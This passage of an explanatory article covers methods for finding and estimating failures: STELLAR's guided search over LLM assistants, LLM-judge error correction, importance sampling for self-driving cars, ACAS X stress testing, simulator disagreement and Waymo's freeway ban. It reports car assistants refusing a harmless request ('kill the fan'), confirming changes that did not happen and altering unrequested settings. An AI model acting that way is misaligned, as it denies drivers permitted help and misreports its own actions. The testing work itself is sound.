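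In each generation, the search also replaces some of the weakest requests, and the researchers compared two ways of choosing the replacements. STELLAR-D draws them at random, while STELLAR-DS draws several candidates for each vacancy and takes the one furthest from the archive. With candidates at distances of 0.12, 0.31 and 0.22, STELLAR-DS would choose the second. This moves the search toward requests unlike any known failure, but the assistant may handle such requests easily.

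### How many failures each method found

The September study covers three tasks: testing whether language models give unsafe answers to malicious requests, testing navigation assistants, and testing assistants that control a car's windows, lights and heating. The navigation and car control tasks each use an open-source assistant and a BMW prototype, bringing the total to five systems. The study ran these systems with eight language models, in 18 configurations.

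Each method had six two-hour runs on each configuration. Sorokin and colleagues put the total at over a million tests, although their average of about 900 per run would give only about half a million. They compared the three guided searches with random sampling and with a combinatorial method that tries to cover the combinations of four features at a time. These are some of the average failure counts per run:

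| Task | Model | STELLAR | STELLAR-D | STELLAR-DS | Combinatorial | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | GPT-4o | 216 | 96 | 114 | 79 | 77 |
| Safety | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 91 | 45 | 49 | 27 | 21 |
| Navigation, open-source | GPT-5 | 209 | 128 | 116 | 49 | 56 |
| Navigation, BMW | GPT-5 | 191 | 137 | 142 | 126 | 123 |
| Car control, open-source | GPT-5 | 133 | 91 | 76 | 66 | 40 |
| Car control, open-source | GPT-4o | 82 | 49 | 43 | 61 | 19 |

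The original STELLAR found the most failures in every row, 1.6 to 4.3 times as many as random sampling. The two diversified versions found fewer, and in the last row the combinatorial method found more than either of them.

On BMW's car-control prototype, guided search had no clear advantage. With GPT-5, STELLAR-D found an average of 31 failures and STELLAR-DS 29, compared with 36 for the combinatorial method and 32 for random sampling. The combinatorial method also found the most failures with Kimi K2 Thinking. Sorokin and colleagues report a significant advantage for guided search with GPT-4o, but with that model STELLAR-DS averaged 278 failures and random sampling 281.

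GPT-4o failed so often that random sampling easily found failures. A high failure rate doesn't explain the GPT-5 result, where all the methods found few. Perhaps GPT-5's failures had little to do with the chosen features, in which case earlier scores would not help a search find more.

### Fewer failures, but of more kinds

To measure variety, Sorokin and colleagues pooled the failures from all the methods and grouped them by the similarity of their requests and replies. A method that finds more failures will usually reach more groups, so they drew equally large random samples from each method's failures and calculated the percentage of groups represented:

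| Task | STELLAR | STELLAR-D | STELLAR-DS | Combinatorial | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 50 | 60 | 58 | 61 | 65 |
| Navigation, open-source | 75 | 84 | 86 | 85 | 82 |
| Navigation, BMW | 94 | 98 | 99 | 94 | 94 |
| Car control, open-source | 47 | 47 | 50 | 28 | 54 |
| Car control, BMW | 95 | 96 | 96 | 95 | 96 |

STELLAR-DS covered more groups than STELLAR on all five systems, though by only one percentage point on the last. On average it covered 78% of the groups, the same as random sampling. It usually finds more failures than random sampling, at a similar level of variety.

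A sample of 50 failures from STELLAR-DS is more varied than a sample of 50 from STELLAR, but an engineer can use all the failures each method finds. With GPT-5 on the open-source navigation assistant, STELLAR found 209 failures and STELLAR-DS found 116. The larger set might cover at least as many groups as the smaller one, but the study doesn't report coverage for the complete sets.

A group of similar texts also doesn't necessarily represent one kind of fault. Requests for a bakery and a hotel may be put in different groups even if the assistant ignored the rating in both. The measure also favours the diversified searches, because they try to spread out the same kind of text embeddings that define the groups.

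A BMW expert with seven years' experience of conversational assistants read 20 tests from each group of failures by BMW's car-control prototype when it used GPT-5, and the researchers merged related groups into six types. The most common was carrying out only part of a request. Others included changing something the driver hadn't mentioned, confirming a change that hadn't happened, and refusing a harmless request. The expert considered all six realistic, but the researchers didn't report which search methods found which types.

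### Requests that don't match their features

The oracle checks the assistant's action against the features, but the assistant receives only the generated text. If the generator leaves out the rating, the oracle may wrongly count this as the assistant's error. Two experts judged an average of 93.5% of 50 generated navigation requests to be valid, and the figure for car control was 96%.

Even a small share of invalid requests can matter, because they are more likely than valid ones to look like failures. If 6.5% of 900 requests are invalid and the assistant fails on 10% of the valid ones, there are about 58 invalid requests and 84 real failures. At worst, if every invalid request counts as a failure, invalid requests would make up 41% of the apparent failures. A search that favours low scores could raise their share further.

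Some of the published failures may be reasonable responses to unclear requests. One request begins "Turn the headlights and the reading light", without "on" or "off". The study counts leaving the lights off as a failure, but a person might not know what to do either. In another example, the driver says to "drop the temperature 25 degrees", and the assistant asks whether to set it to 25°C. The study calls this question unnecessary, but lowering the temperature by 25 degrees, as the driver literally asked, would make the car freezing cold.

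The example of an unrequested change is also doubtful. A driver asks about the temperature, climate control and seat heating, and the assistant also closes the windows and turns off the headlights. The example of a false confirmation starts with the same words and gets the same reply, but the driver then complains that the windows are open and the headlights are blaring. If both examples come from one test, the assistant was responding to the complaint. In both, the driver also asks for 28 degrees, although the temperature feature only goes up to 26.

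### Errors made by the judge

Model-based judges are now common in this kind of testing. *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (2026), for example, used one to decide whether car-manual assistants had left out a safety warning. Sorokin and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o-mini, against people's verdicts:

| Task | Examples | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1,000 | 0.79 |
| Navigation | 30 | 0.71 |
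| Car control | 50 | 0.96 |

F1 combines precision, the share of the judge's reported failures that are real, with recall, the share of real failures that the judge reports. If both are 0.79, about one in five reported failures is false and the judge misses about one in five real ones. But quite different mixes of these errors can give the same F1. The safety results depend entirely on the judge, whereas the other two tasks also compare the assistant's output with structured data.

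Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how such errors distort a reported rate. If r is the true failure rate, s is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and f is the share of good replies that it wrongly flags, the reported rate is

m = r × s + (1 − r) × f

Suppose the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good replies. If 40% of replies are bad, it flags 42%, which is close. If only 2% are bad, it flags 11.6%, and fewer than one in six of those are real failures. Rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

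r = (m − f) / (s − f) = (0.116 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.02

The correction works only if s and f are the same for the tests as for the examples used to measure them. A guided search makes this unlikely because it keeps the requests with the lowest scores, including those that the judge scored too low by mistake. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that results can be biased when a judge's accuracy varies across the tests. A direct remedy is to have people check a random sample of the failures from each search method.

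A judge's accuracy can also depend on which model it is assessing. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured accuracy on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Applying the same correction to both models can make the worse one look better, as happened in Fiedler's experiments. Comparing counts between models in the STELLAR studies therefore gives weaker evidence than comparing counts between search methods on the same model.

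Asking the judge several times doesn't necessarily help. GPT-4o-mini's F1 score was 0.69 when it rated each navigation reply three times, compared with 0.71 when it rated each reply once. A likely reason is that a model tends to repeat its own errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that in panels of copies of one Qwen3 model, the correlation between the judges' errors was at least 0.94, so a majority vote mostly repeated them.

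Newer judges may do better. Negi and colleagues compared six models with the majority verdict of 12 people on 37 in-car conversations. GPT-5 reached an F1 score of 0.97 and GPT-5-mini 0.94, which was also the people's average. The scores in the table come from different conversations, so they aren't directly comparable with these. *Catching One in Five* (2026) also cites evidence that GPT-4 and Claude found far fewer of the real errors in model responses than people did.

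### Time limits and older models

Every method had two hours per run, so the number of tests depended on how quickly the models answered. A run can fit 1,440 tests at five seconds each, or 720 at ten seconds each. If 10% of the tests fail in both cases, the faster system has 144 failures and the slower one 72, although they are equally reliable. In Negi and colleagues' study, a four-hour run of the simpler method completed 61 to 214 conversations, depending on the model's speed.

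Sorokin and colleagues repeated unusually slow runs and excluded models that regularly took more than ten seconds per request. They also excluded some small models that failed over 90% of the navigation tests. These choices made the experiments manageable but limited the results to models that were fairly fast and not too weak.

The January study also reported failures as a share of all tests, which removes most of the effect of speed. In STELLAR's safety tests, the share ranged from 27% for GPT-5-Chat to 80% for the small model Mistral 7B. These shares apply only to the tests the search chose, as do the failure rates in the braking study's trees.

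Several of the tested models are no longer current. GPT-4o, which the September study ran on all five systems, and the judge both date from 2024, and newer models have replaced GPT-5. The failure counts are for those older models, but the search method can be applied to newer ones.

### Testing one feature at a time

Both STELLAR papers link failures to features by looking at examples, and neither compares failure rates for different values of a feature. In one example, a driver asks the assistant to "kill the fan" and it refuses. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that the slang made the request look malicious. This is plausible, but they don't report repeating the request with "turn off" in place of "kill".

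The January study sorted the BMW navigation assistant's failures into nine types and attributed two of them to perturbations. In an example of one of these two types, the assistant replied in German to "Schau me please a bar". "Schau" is a German word that sounds like "show", so the explanation is convincing for that request, but the example doesn't show how often sound-alike words cause failures.

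A controlled comparison would change one feature and hold the others fixed. To test slang, an engineer could make two versions of each of 50 descriptions, one with slang set to "neutral" and one with it set to "slangy", leaving the venue, cuisine, politeness and errors unchanged. The generator would write five requests for each version, since a single request might fail because of one word. The assistant would answer each request three times, because its replies can vary. At five seconds each, these 1,500 tests would take just over two hours, about as long as one run of the search.

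The engineer also needs to know how much the results change when the slang setting stays the same. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning altered 14.1% of the answers, and the difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% alone does not show that the model is sensitive to gender.

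For slang, the five neutral requests written from each description provide this baseline. If two neutral requests lead to different results for 14% of descriptions, and a neutral and a slangy request do so for 15%, slang itself has little effect. The direction of the changes also matters. Slang is probably making the assistant less reliable overall if 30% of the slangy requests fail and only 12% of the neutral ones do, but not if about as many results go from fail to pass as from pass to fail.

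A generator asked to make a request slangy may also make it shorter or ruder, or drop one of its conditions. *RATE* (2024), which studies models that score text, found that rewriting one attribute can also alter grammar or tone. Its method rewrites the text a second time to restore the original attribute, so that both versions compared have been through the rewriting model. People or a separate program should also check that each request still contains all the intended content.

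Simple errors are easier to isolate because a program can insert them without rewriting the sentence. *perturber* (2026) describes an experiment that altered the wording of 1,172 multiple-choice questions but not their answer options. Realistic typos lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, repeated letters by 1.9, easily confused words by 0.9 and extra spaces by 0.3.

The effect of an error can also depend on the rest of the request, much as rain mattered mainly at night for the pedestrian detector. Sorokin and colleagues found that the car-control assistant was especially likely to skip part of a request that involved several components or contained errors. To separate these two effects, an engineer could write requests for one component and for three, then run each both intact and with a word missing. If the missing word causes many more failures in the three-component requests, the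 error's effect depends on the number of components.

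## Driving and flight: from failures found to a failure rate

Anyone deciding whether to allow a system on the road or in the air will want to know how often it will fail in use. The share of failing tests in a search doesn't measure this, because the search picks tests that are likely to fail. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in a simulated scene where another vehicle cuts in front of it. At each moment they added an error to the truck's estimate of where that vehicle was. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs with random errors, but it crashed in 94.6% of 300 runs when a trained search algorithm chose the errors.

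With no failures in 2,000 random runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.15%. The 94.6% mostly reflects how well the search works rather than the failure rate. In preliminary trials on the same scene, changing the search's settings moved this share from 3% to 100%.

Corso and colleagues therefore treat finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as three separate tasks. The searches for collisions and misread digits were attempts at the first task. The other two also need a model of how likely each scenario is.

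### Weighting each failure

Let p(x) be the probability that scenario x occurs in real use, and let F(x) be 1 if the system fails in that scenario and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is

P = Σ p(x) F(x)

Suppose a tester picks scenarios with different probabilities, q(x). Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing, provided that q(x) is above zero wherever the system can fail in use:

P = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × F(x)

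This is the average value of F(x) × p(x)/q(x) over scenarios drawn with probabilities q(x). The tester can therefore run N such tests and estimate the rate as

P ≈ (1/N) × Σ F(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

The method is called importance sampling. It weights each failure by its probability in real use divided by its probability of being sampled.

Suppose a car fails in 70% of the scenarios in one region, and such scenarios come up once in 10,000 trips. The region adds 0.7 × 0.0001 = 0.00007 to the failure rate, or 7 failures per 100,000 trips. The number of failures that the search finds there makes no difference, because the weights cancel it out:

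| Tests in the region, out of 1,000 | Failures | Weight of each failure | Failures per 100,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 350 | 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002 | 7 |
| 900 | 630 | 0.0001 / 0.9 = 0.00011 | 7 |

Now suppose that in the first case, one of the 500 tests outside the region also fails. Its weight is 0.9999/0.5, or about 2, so it adds about 200 failures per 100,000 trips to the estimate, nearly 30 times as much as the other 350 failures together. An estimate that depends so heavily on one failure is very unreliable, and making it more precise would take more tests of ordinary trips.

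The formula works only if the tester knows q(x). A genetic algorithm builds each scenario from earlier ones, so its sampling probabilities are usually too complicated to calculate. A tester therefore can't reweight the failure rates in the braking study's decision trees, and would need new random tests.

### The most likely path to a near-collision

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) looked for the most likely failures of ACAS X, software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is too close. The designers of ACAS X worked out its rules by optimisation instead of having a model learn them from data, so it is not a machine learning model. A failure here is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

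Almost any collision avoidance system will fail if another pilot suddenly swerves into the aircraft, so finding a failure is not enough. Adaptive stress testing looks for failures that need as little bad luck as possible. The simulation moves forward one second at a time, and at each step the search chooses the pilots' manoeuvres. Its reward has two parts:

- at each step, the logarithm of the probability of the chosen manoeuvre;
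- at the end, a fixed bonus for a near-collision, or a penalty equal to the closest distance if there was none.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Suppose two three-step paths both end in a near-collision. If the manoeuvres in the first have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the path has a probability of 0.01 and the logarithms add up to −4.6. If each manoeuvre in the second has a probability of 0.1, the path has a probability of 0.001 and the logarithms add up to −6.9, so the search ranks the first path higher.

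Lee and colleagues had access to ACAS X only as a compiled program that hid its internal state. They therefore let the search choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. Replaying the same seeds recreates a flight exactly, so the search can return to a promising moment and try a different continuation. It builds a tree of these continuations and spends most of its runs on the branches with the best rewards, while still exploring ones it has rarely tried.

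The search found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft and 25 of 100 with three. Plain random simulation found none in the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time. The 18% is the share of starting positions from which the search could produce a failure, which is different from the probability that an encounter ends in one. Lee and colleagues cite a separate study for that probability, which simulated almost six million encounters with a later version of ACAS X. It estimated 1.7 failures per 10,000 encounters, about a thousandth of 18%, compared with 2.2 per 10,000 for the older system, TCAS.

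The failure rate is the total probability of all paths that end in failure, so even the exact probability of the most likely one would not give it. For example, 10,000 different paths with a probability of one in ten million each add up to one in 1,000, which is more than a single path with a probability of one in a million contributes.

The paths are more useful for diagnosis. In one case, the software told three aircraft to follow the same climb rate, so they flew towards each other without gaining vertical separation. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and each had received conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it. Most of the other failures had several causes, such as two aircraft turning towards each other and crossing in altitude before the pilots responded.

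Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which only one of the two systems fails. They searched from 2,700 starting positions and found failures specific to ACAS X in 10 and failures specific to TCAS in 22. These counts agree with the random simulations that ACAS X is safer, but they don't show by how much.

### Estimating a rate for a learned driver

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) used importance sampling to estimate how often a car driven by a neural network gets into danger on a highway. It tested one network that uses lidar (laser range-finding) and another that steers from camera images. Each drove a simulated two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California with five other cars.

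To get p(x), they trained networks to imitate the drivers in public recordings of real traffic, and used the differences between these networks to represent the range of human driving styles. A scenario consists of a driving style, described by 404 network weights, and each car's starting position, angle and speed. The score is the shortest time to collision at any point in the run. A run counts as dangerous if this falls below a threshold such as 0.14 seconds. (The time is measured from the centre of the tested car, so it stays above zero even in a crash.)

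With plain random sampling, estimating a small probability p to within a relative error of ε takes about 1/(pε²) runs, so an event with a probability of one in 100,000 needs about ten million runs for an error of 10%. O'Kelly and colleagues reduced this with the cross-entropy method:

1. Draw scenarios from the current sampling distribution, run them, and pick out the most dangerous 1%.
2. Shift the sampling distribution towards these scenarios, giving more weight to those that are likely in real traffic.
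3. Repeat, then draw a final sample from the best distribution found and apply the importance-sampling formula.

The first rounds may contain no run below the threshold, so the method works from the worst 1% of runs and approaches the threshold gradually. By the end, the sampler was boxing in the tested car with the other cars and making the cars behind it 20% faster.

For the lidar network, the estimated numbers of dangerous runs per million, with their standard errors, were:

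| Time to collision below | Plain sampling, 1.3 million runs | Plain sampling, 100,000 runs | Importance sampling, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12 ± 3 | 20 ± 14 | 20 ± 9 |
| 0.15 s | 81 ± 8 | 100 ± 32 | 66 ± 15 |
| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

In the first row, the estimate from 100,000 plain runs comes from only two dangerous runs. Importance sampling has a clearly smaller error for the two rarest events and no advantage for the most common one. O'Kelly and colleagues report that, across all their experiments, importance sampling produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling.

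The table leaves out the runs used to train the sampler, which were 100 rounds of 5,000. If all 600,000 runs had gone to plain sampling, the standard error in the first row would have been about 4.5, half that of importance sampling. The method is easier to justify for the camera network, whose simulations were about 15 times slower. O'Kelly and colleagues reused the settings they had tuned on the lidar network, so training took only 20,000 runs. With a final sample of 50,000, the estimate for a threshold of 0.22 seconds was 59 ± 18 per million, compared with 113 ± 46 for 50,000 plain runs. Adding 20,000 runs to the plain sample to match the training would not have closed that gap in precision.

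The importance-sampling estimates may also be biased low. At the 0.19-second threshold, the estimate for the lidar network is 19% below the one from 1.3 million plain runs, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. All four published estimates for the camera network are also below those from plain sampling. This could be chance, especially since the estimates at different thresholds share the same runs, but the sampler may also be missing some kinds of dangerous traffic.

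Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes it as turning one small probability into a product of larger ones. If a car comes within 5 metres of a pedestrian in 10% of runs, within 2 metres in 10% of those, and hits the pedestrian in 10% of those, the probability of a collision is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. *From Research to Practice* (2026) reports that industry practitioners said they already use similar techniques, but that scenario spaces with many variables are a key limitation.

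### A failure rate from a fitted boundary

A tester who knows where the boundary between passing and failing lies can calculate the failure rate by adding up the probability of everything on the failing side. *An efficient, accurate, and interpretable machine learning method* (Zhu and Estep, 2026) estimates the failure rate this way, using a surrogate boundary made of straight pieces.

Their method first concentrates its tests near the boundary. If a test scores 3 above the failure threshold, and the score changes by 2 per unit of distance, the boundary is about 1.5 units away. The method draws a smaller sphere around the test, here with a radius of 1, and places no new tests inside it. As spheres fill the areas that are clearly safe or clearly failing, new tests must go into the gaps along the boundary.

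The method then finds boundary pairs. Each pair consists of a passing test and a failing test, with no other test inside the sphere whose diameter is the line between them. The method groups neighbouring pairs, fits a straight boundary to each group, and tilts it to match the direction in which the score changes fastest. Finally, it draws thousands of random points, classifies them with the fitted boundary instead of running the real model, and reports the share that fail.

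Zhu and Estep applied this to a model of three competing species with nine uncertain parameters, estimating the probability that the third species keeps a population above a set level. With 20 to 1,000 runs of the model, their estimates varied significantly less than those from the same number of plain random runs, but were slightly too high on average. They also discarded the two most extreme estimates, which would make any method's estimates appear to vary less.

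"Interpretable" here means that the fitted boundary follows the shape of the true one. An engineer could use the slope of each straight piece to see which variables matter most at that point. Zhu and Estep did not test whether people find the boundaries easier to understand.

The method would need changes before it could estimate a failure rate for a self-driving car. It requires the slope of the score, which is easy to calculate for equations but not for a driving simulator that the tester can't see inside. It also assumes that all parameter values are equally likely. That assumption is easier to fix, since the boundary doesn't depend on how often each scenario occurs and the random points in the last step could come from real traffic data.

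Failure rates are harder to estimate when failures are rare. On the method's four test problems, failures took up between 12% and 54% of the space. If a system fails once in 100,000 trips and the fitted boundary wrongly puts 0.1% of the safe trips on the failing side, the estimate will be about 101 failures per 100,000 trips instead of one.

### How often each scenario occurs

All these estimates depend on the operational distribution, as the pedestrian detector's overall accuracy does. If the region in the worked example comes up once in 1,000 trips rather than once in 10,000, it causes 70 failures per 100,000 trips instead of 7.

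The estimates for ACAS X show how large this effect can be. With the same software and only a different mix of encounters, the probability of a near-collision was 1.7 per 10,000 encounters in one set, 3.6 in another and 187 in a third.

A traffic model's accuracy also depends on its data. O'Kelly and colleagues learned driving styles from recordings of people driving among other people, and they acknowledge that such data doesn't show how people behave around self-driving cars. They chose the distributions of starting positions and speeds themselves. The ACAS X study's model of pilots similarly left out the early traffic warnings that pilots receive, so Lee and colleagues think sudden dives towards another aircraft are even rarer than the model predicts.

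Warner and colleagues assume the truck's sensor errors are as large as the safety specification allows, rather than measuring the real ones. Any sensor that meets the specification should then do at least as well as the simulated one. This precaution is sensible, but whether it works depends on the pattern of errors as well as their size. Their model draws a new error at each step, so the same large error is extremely unlikely to last several seconds in simulation, though a misaligned sensor could easily cause this.

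*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* criticises studies that report failure rates without evidence that the rates reflect what happens on real roads.

### Failure regions that the sampler misses

Importance sampling can't correct for a region it never samples. Suppose the region in the worked example causes 7 failures per 100,000 trips, and the sampler has missed another region that causes 20. The estimate will settle at 7, and its standard error will keep shrinking as the tester adds runs.

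A search that heavily favours failures is especially prone to this. In the truck study, adaptive stress testing tended to find collisions that followed a similar pattern. A second method, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous runs, caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and far more likely under the assumed errors. An engineer who judged the two methods by their share of failures would probably have chosen adaptive stress testing, even though its results are less informative about real risk.

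*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) uses a mixture of sampling distributions, so that different parts can cover different failure regions. In its numerical examples, the method accurately estimated failure probabilities from one in 100 down to one in 100,000. But the mixture adapts to failures already found, so it can still leave out a small region that the early samples missed.

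A simple safeguard is to draw some of the tests, say 10%, directly from the operational distribution. Every scenario that occurs in use then has some chance of being selected, and no failure can have a weight above 10. The tests can still miss a region of failures. If 1,000 of 10,000 tests are ordinary trips, they have only an 18% chance of including a failure from the region that causes 20 failures per 100,000 trips.

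### Two simulators, two sets of failures

The estimate also depends on F(x), the simulator's result for whether the system fails. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) checked whether two commercial car simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, give the same results for a camera-based system that warns drivers about pedestrians. They made the scene as simple as they could, with one pedestrian crossing a straight road from the right. Five variables set the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and starting position.

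They ran the same genetic search 40 times in each simulator, which gave 400 scenarios from each. A safety violation was a collision or near miss in which the system failed to detect the pedestrian. The search found 229 violations in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC, so by that count the simulators look interchangeable. Then Borg and colleagues ran each set of scenarios in the other simulator:

| Source of the 400 scenarios | Violations in PreScan | Violations in Pro-SiVIC | Original violations that recurred |
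|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 116 | 78 of 229 (34%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 212 | 236 | 212 of 236 (90%) |

On the PreScan scenarios, the system fails 57% of the time in PreScan and 29% in Pro-SiVIC. Some drop is expected, because each search picked scenarios that went badly in its own simulator. But that selection affects both directions equally, so it doesn't explain why Pro-SiVIC's violations recurred in the other simulator so much more often than PreScan's.

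Of the 151 PreScan violations that did not recur, 106 disappeared because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other, and 45 because the system now detected the pedestrian. The simulators move cars and people slightly differently and use different sensor models. Small visual differences also remained. PreScan's pedestrian was a man who swung his arms as he ran, and Pro-SiVIC's was a woman who pumped hers like a sprinter.

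The two simulators also disagreed about which features led to failures. Borg and colleagues fitted a decision tree to each set of results. In PreScan, most violations involved a car travelling faster than 68 km/h. The tree for Pro-SiVIC instead used the pedestrian's direction and speed. The only finding that held in both simulators was that the system always failed when the car travelled at 72 km/h or more. An engineer with only one simulator could not have known which of its findings would hold in the other.

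Borg and colleagues recommend testing in more than one simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) found that running several simulators during the search turns up more failures that they agree on, and suggests at least rechecking the final failures in a second simulator. Agreement makes a failure more credible, but discarding the other failures is risky because nobody knows which simulator was right about the 151 violations that disappeared.

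*SimFusion* (2026) deals with a low-fidelity simulator, which takes less compute, and a high-fidelity one. If a failure occurs only in the low-fidelity simulator, the search wastes effort on a false alarm. If it occurs only in the high-fidelity one, a search that relies on the low-fidelity simulator misses a genuine failure, which is worse. False alarms make the estimated failure rate too high, and missed failures make it too low. These errors may partly cancel out, so the rate can be roughly right even when the low-fidelity simulator is wrong about which scenarios fail.

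### Waymo's crash record and the freeway ban

Measuring a failure rate from real driving requires no simulator or weights, because the scenarios already occur at their real frequency. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has driven enough miles to report an average. According to the company's figures in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), its taxis had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than comparable human drivers, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

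On November 11, 2026, California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101. In a separate incident, one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

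The average and the ban are consistent. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they don't count as crashes. Even if such scenes did lead to crashes, they might barely affect the average. If they made up one mile in 10,000 and had 100 times the usual crash rate, the overall rate would rise by only about 1%. Freeways are probably a small part of the record. Waymo used them in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), and it began offering freeway trips to passengers in California only in November 2025.

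Averages can also differ widely between places. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which covered roughly 50 million driverless miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. But ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the reductions by city as 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, so the overall figure greatly overstates the reduction in San Francisco.

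The incidents are just as incomplete without the average. Three cars entered a closure, so the failure can happen, but the reports don't include how many closures Waymo's cars handled correctly. The incidents also don't show whether replacing the cars with human drivers would make the roads safer. The crash record is much better evidence on that, although Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher, told Sataua that Waymo's software keeps changing, so miles driven with older versions may reveal little about the current one.

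Checking a repair also requires scenario-level results. After similar incidents in May led to an earlier restriction, Waymo made corrections and gradually brought freeway rides back from late July, but the cars kept entering construction zones. To get the ban lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and adding more miles to the average won't show that.
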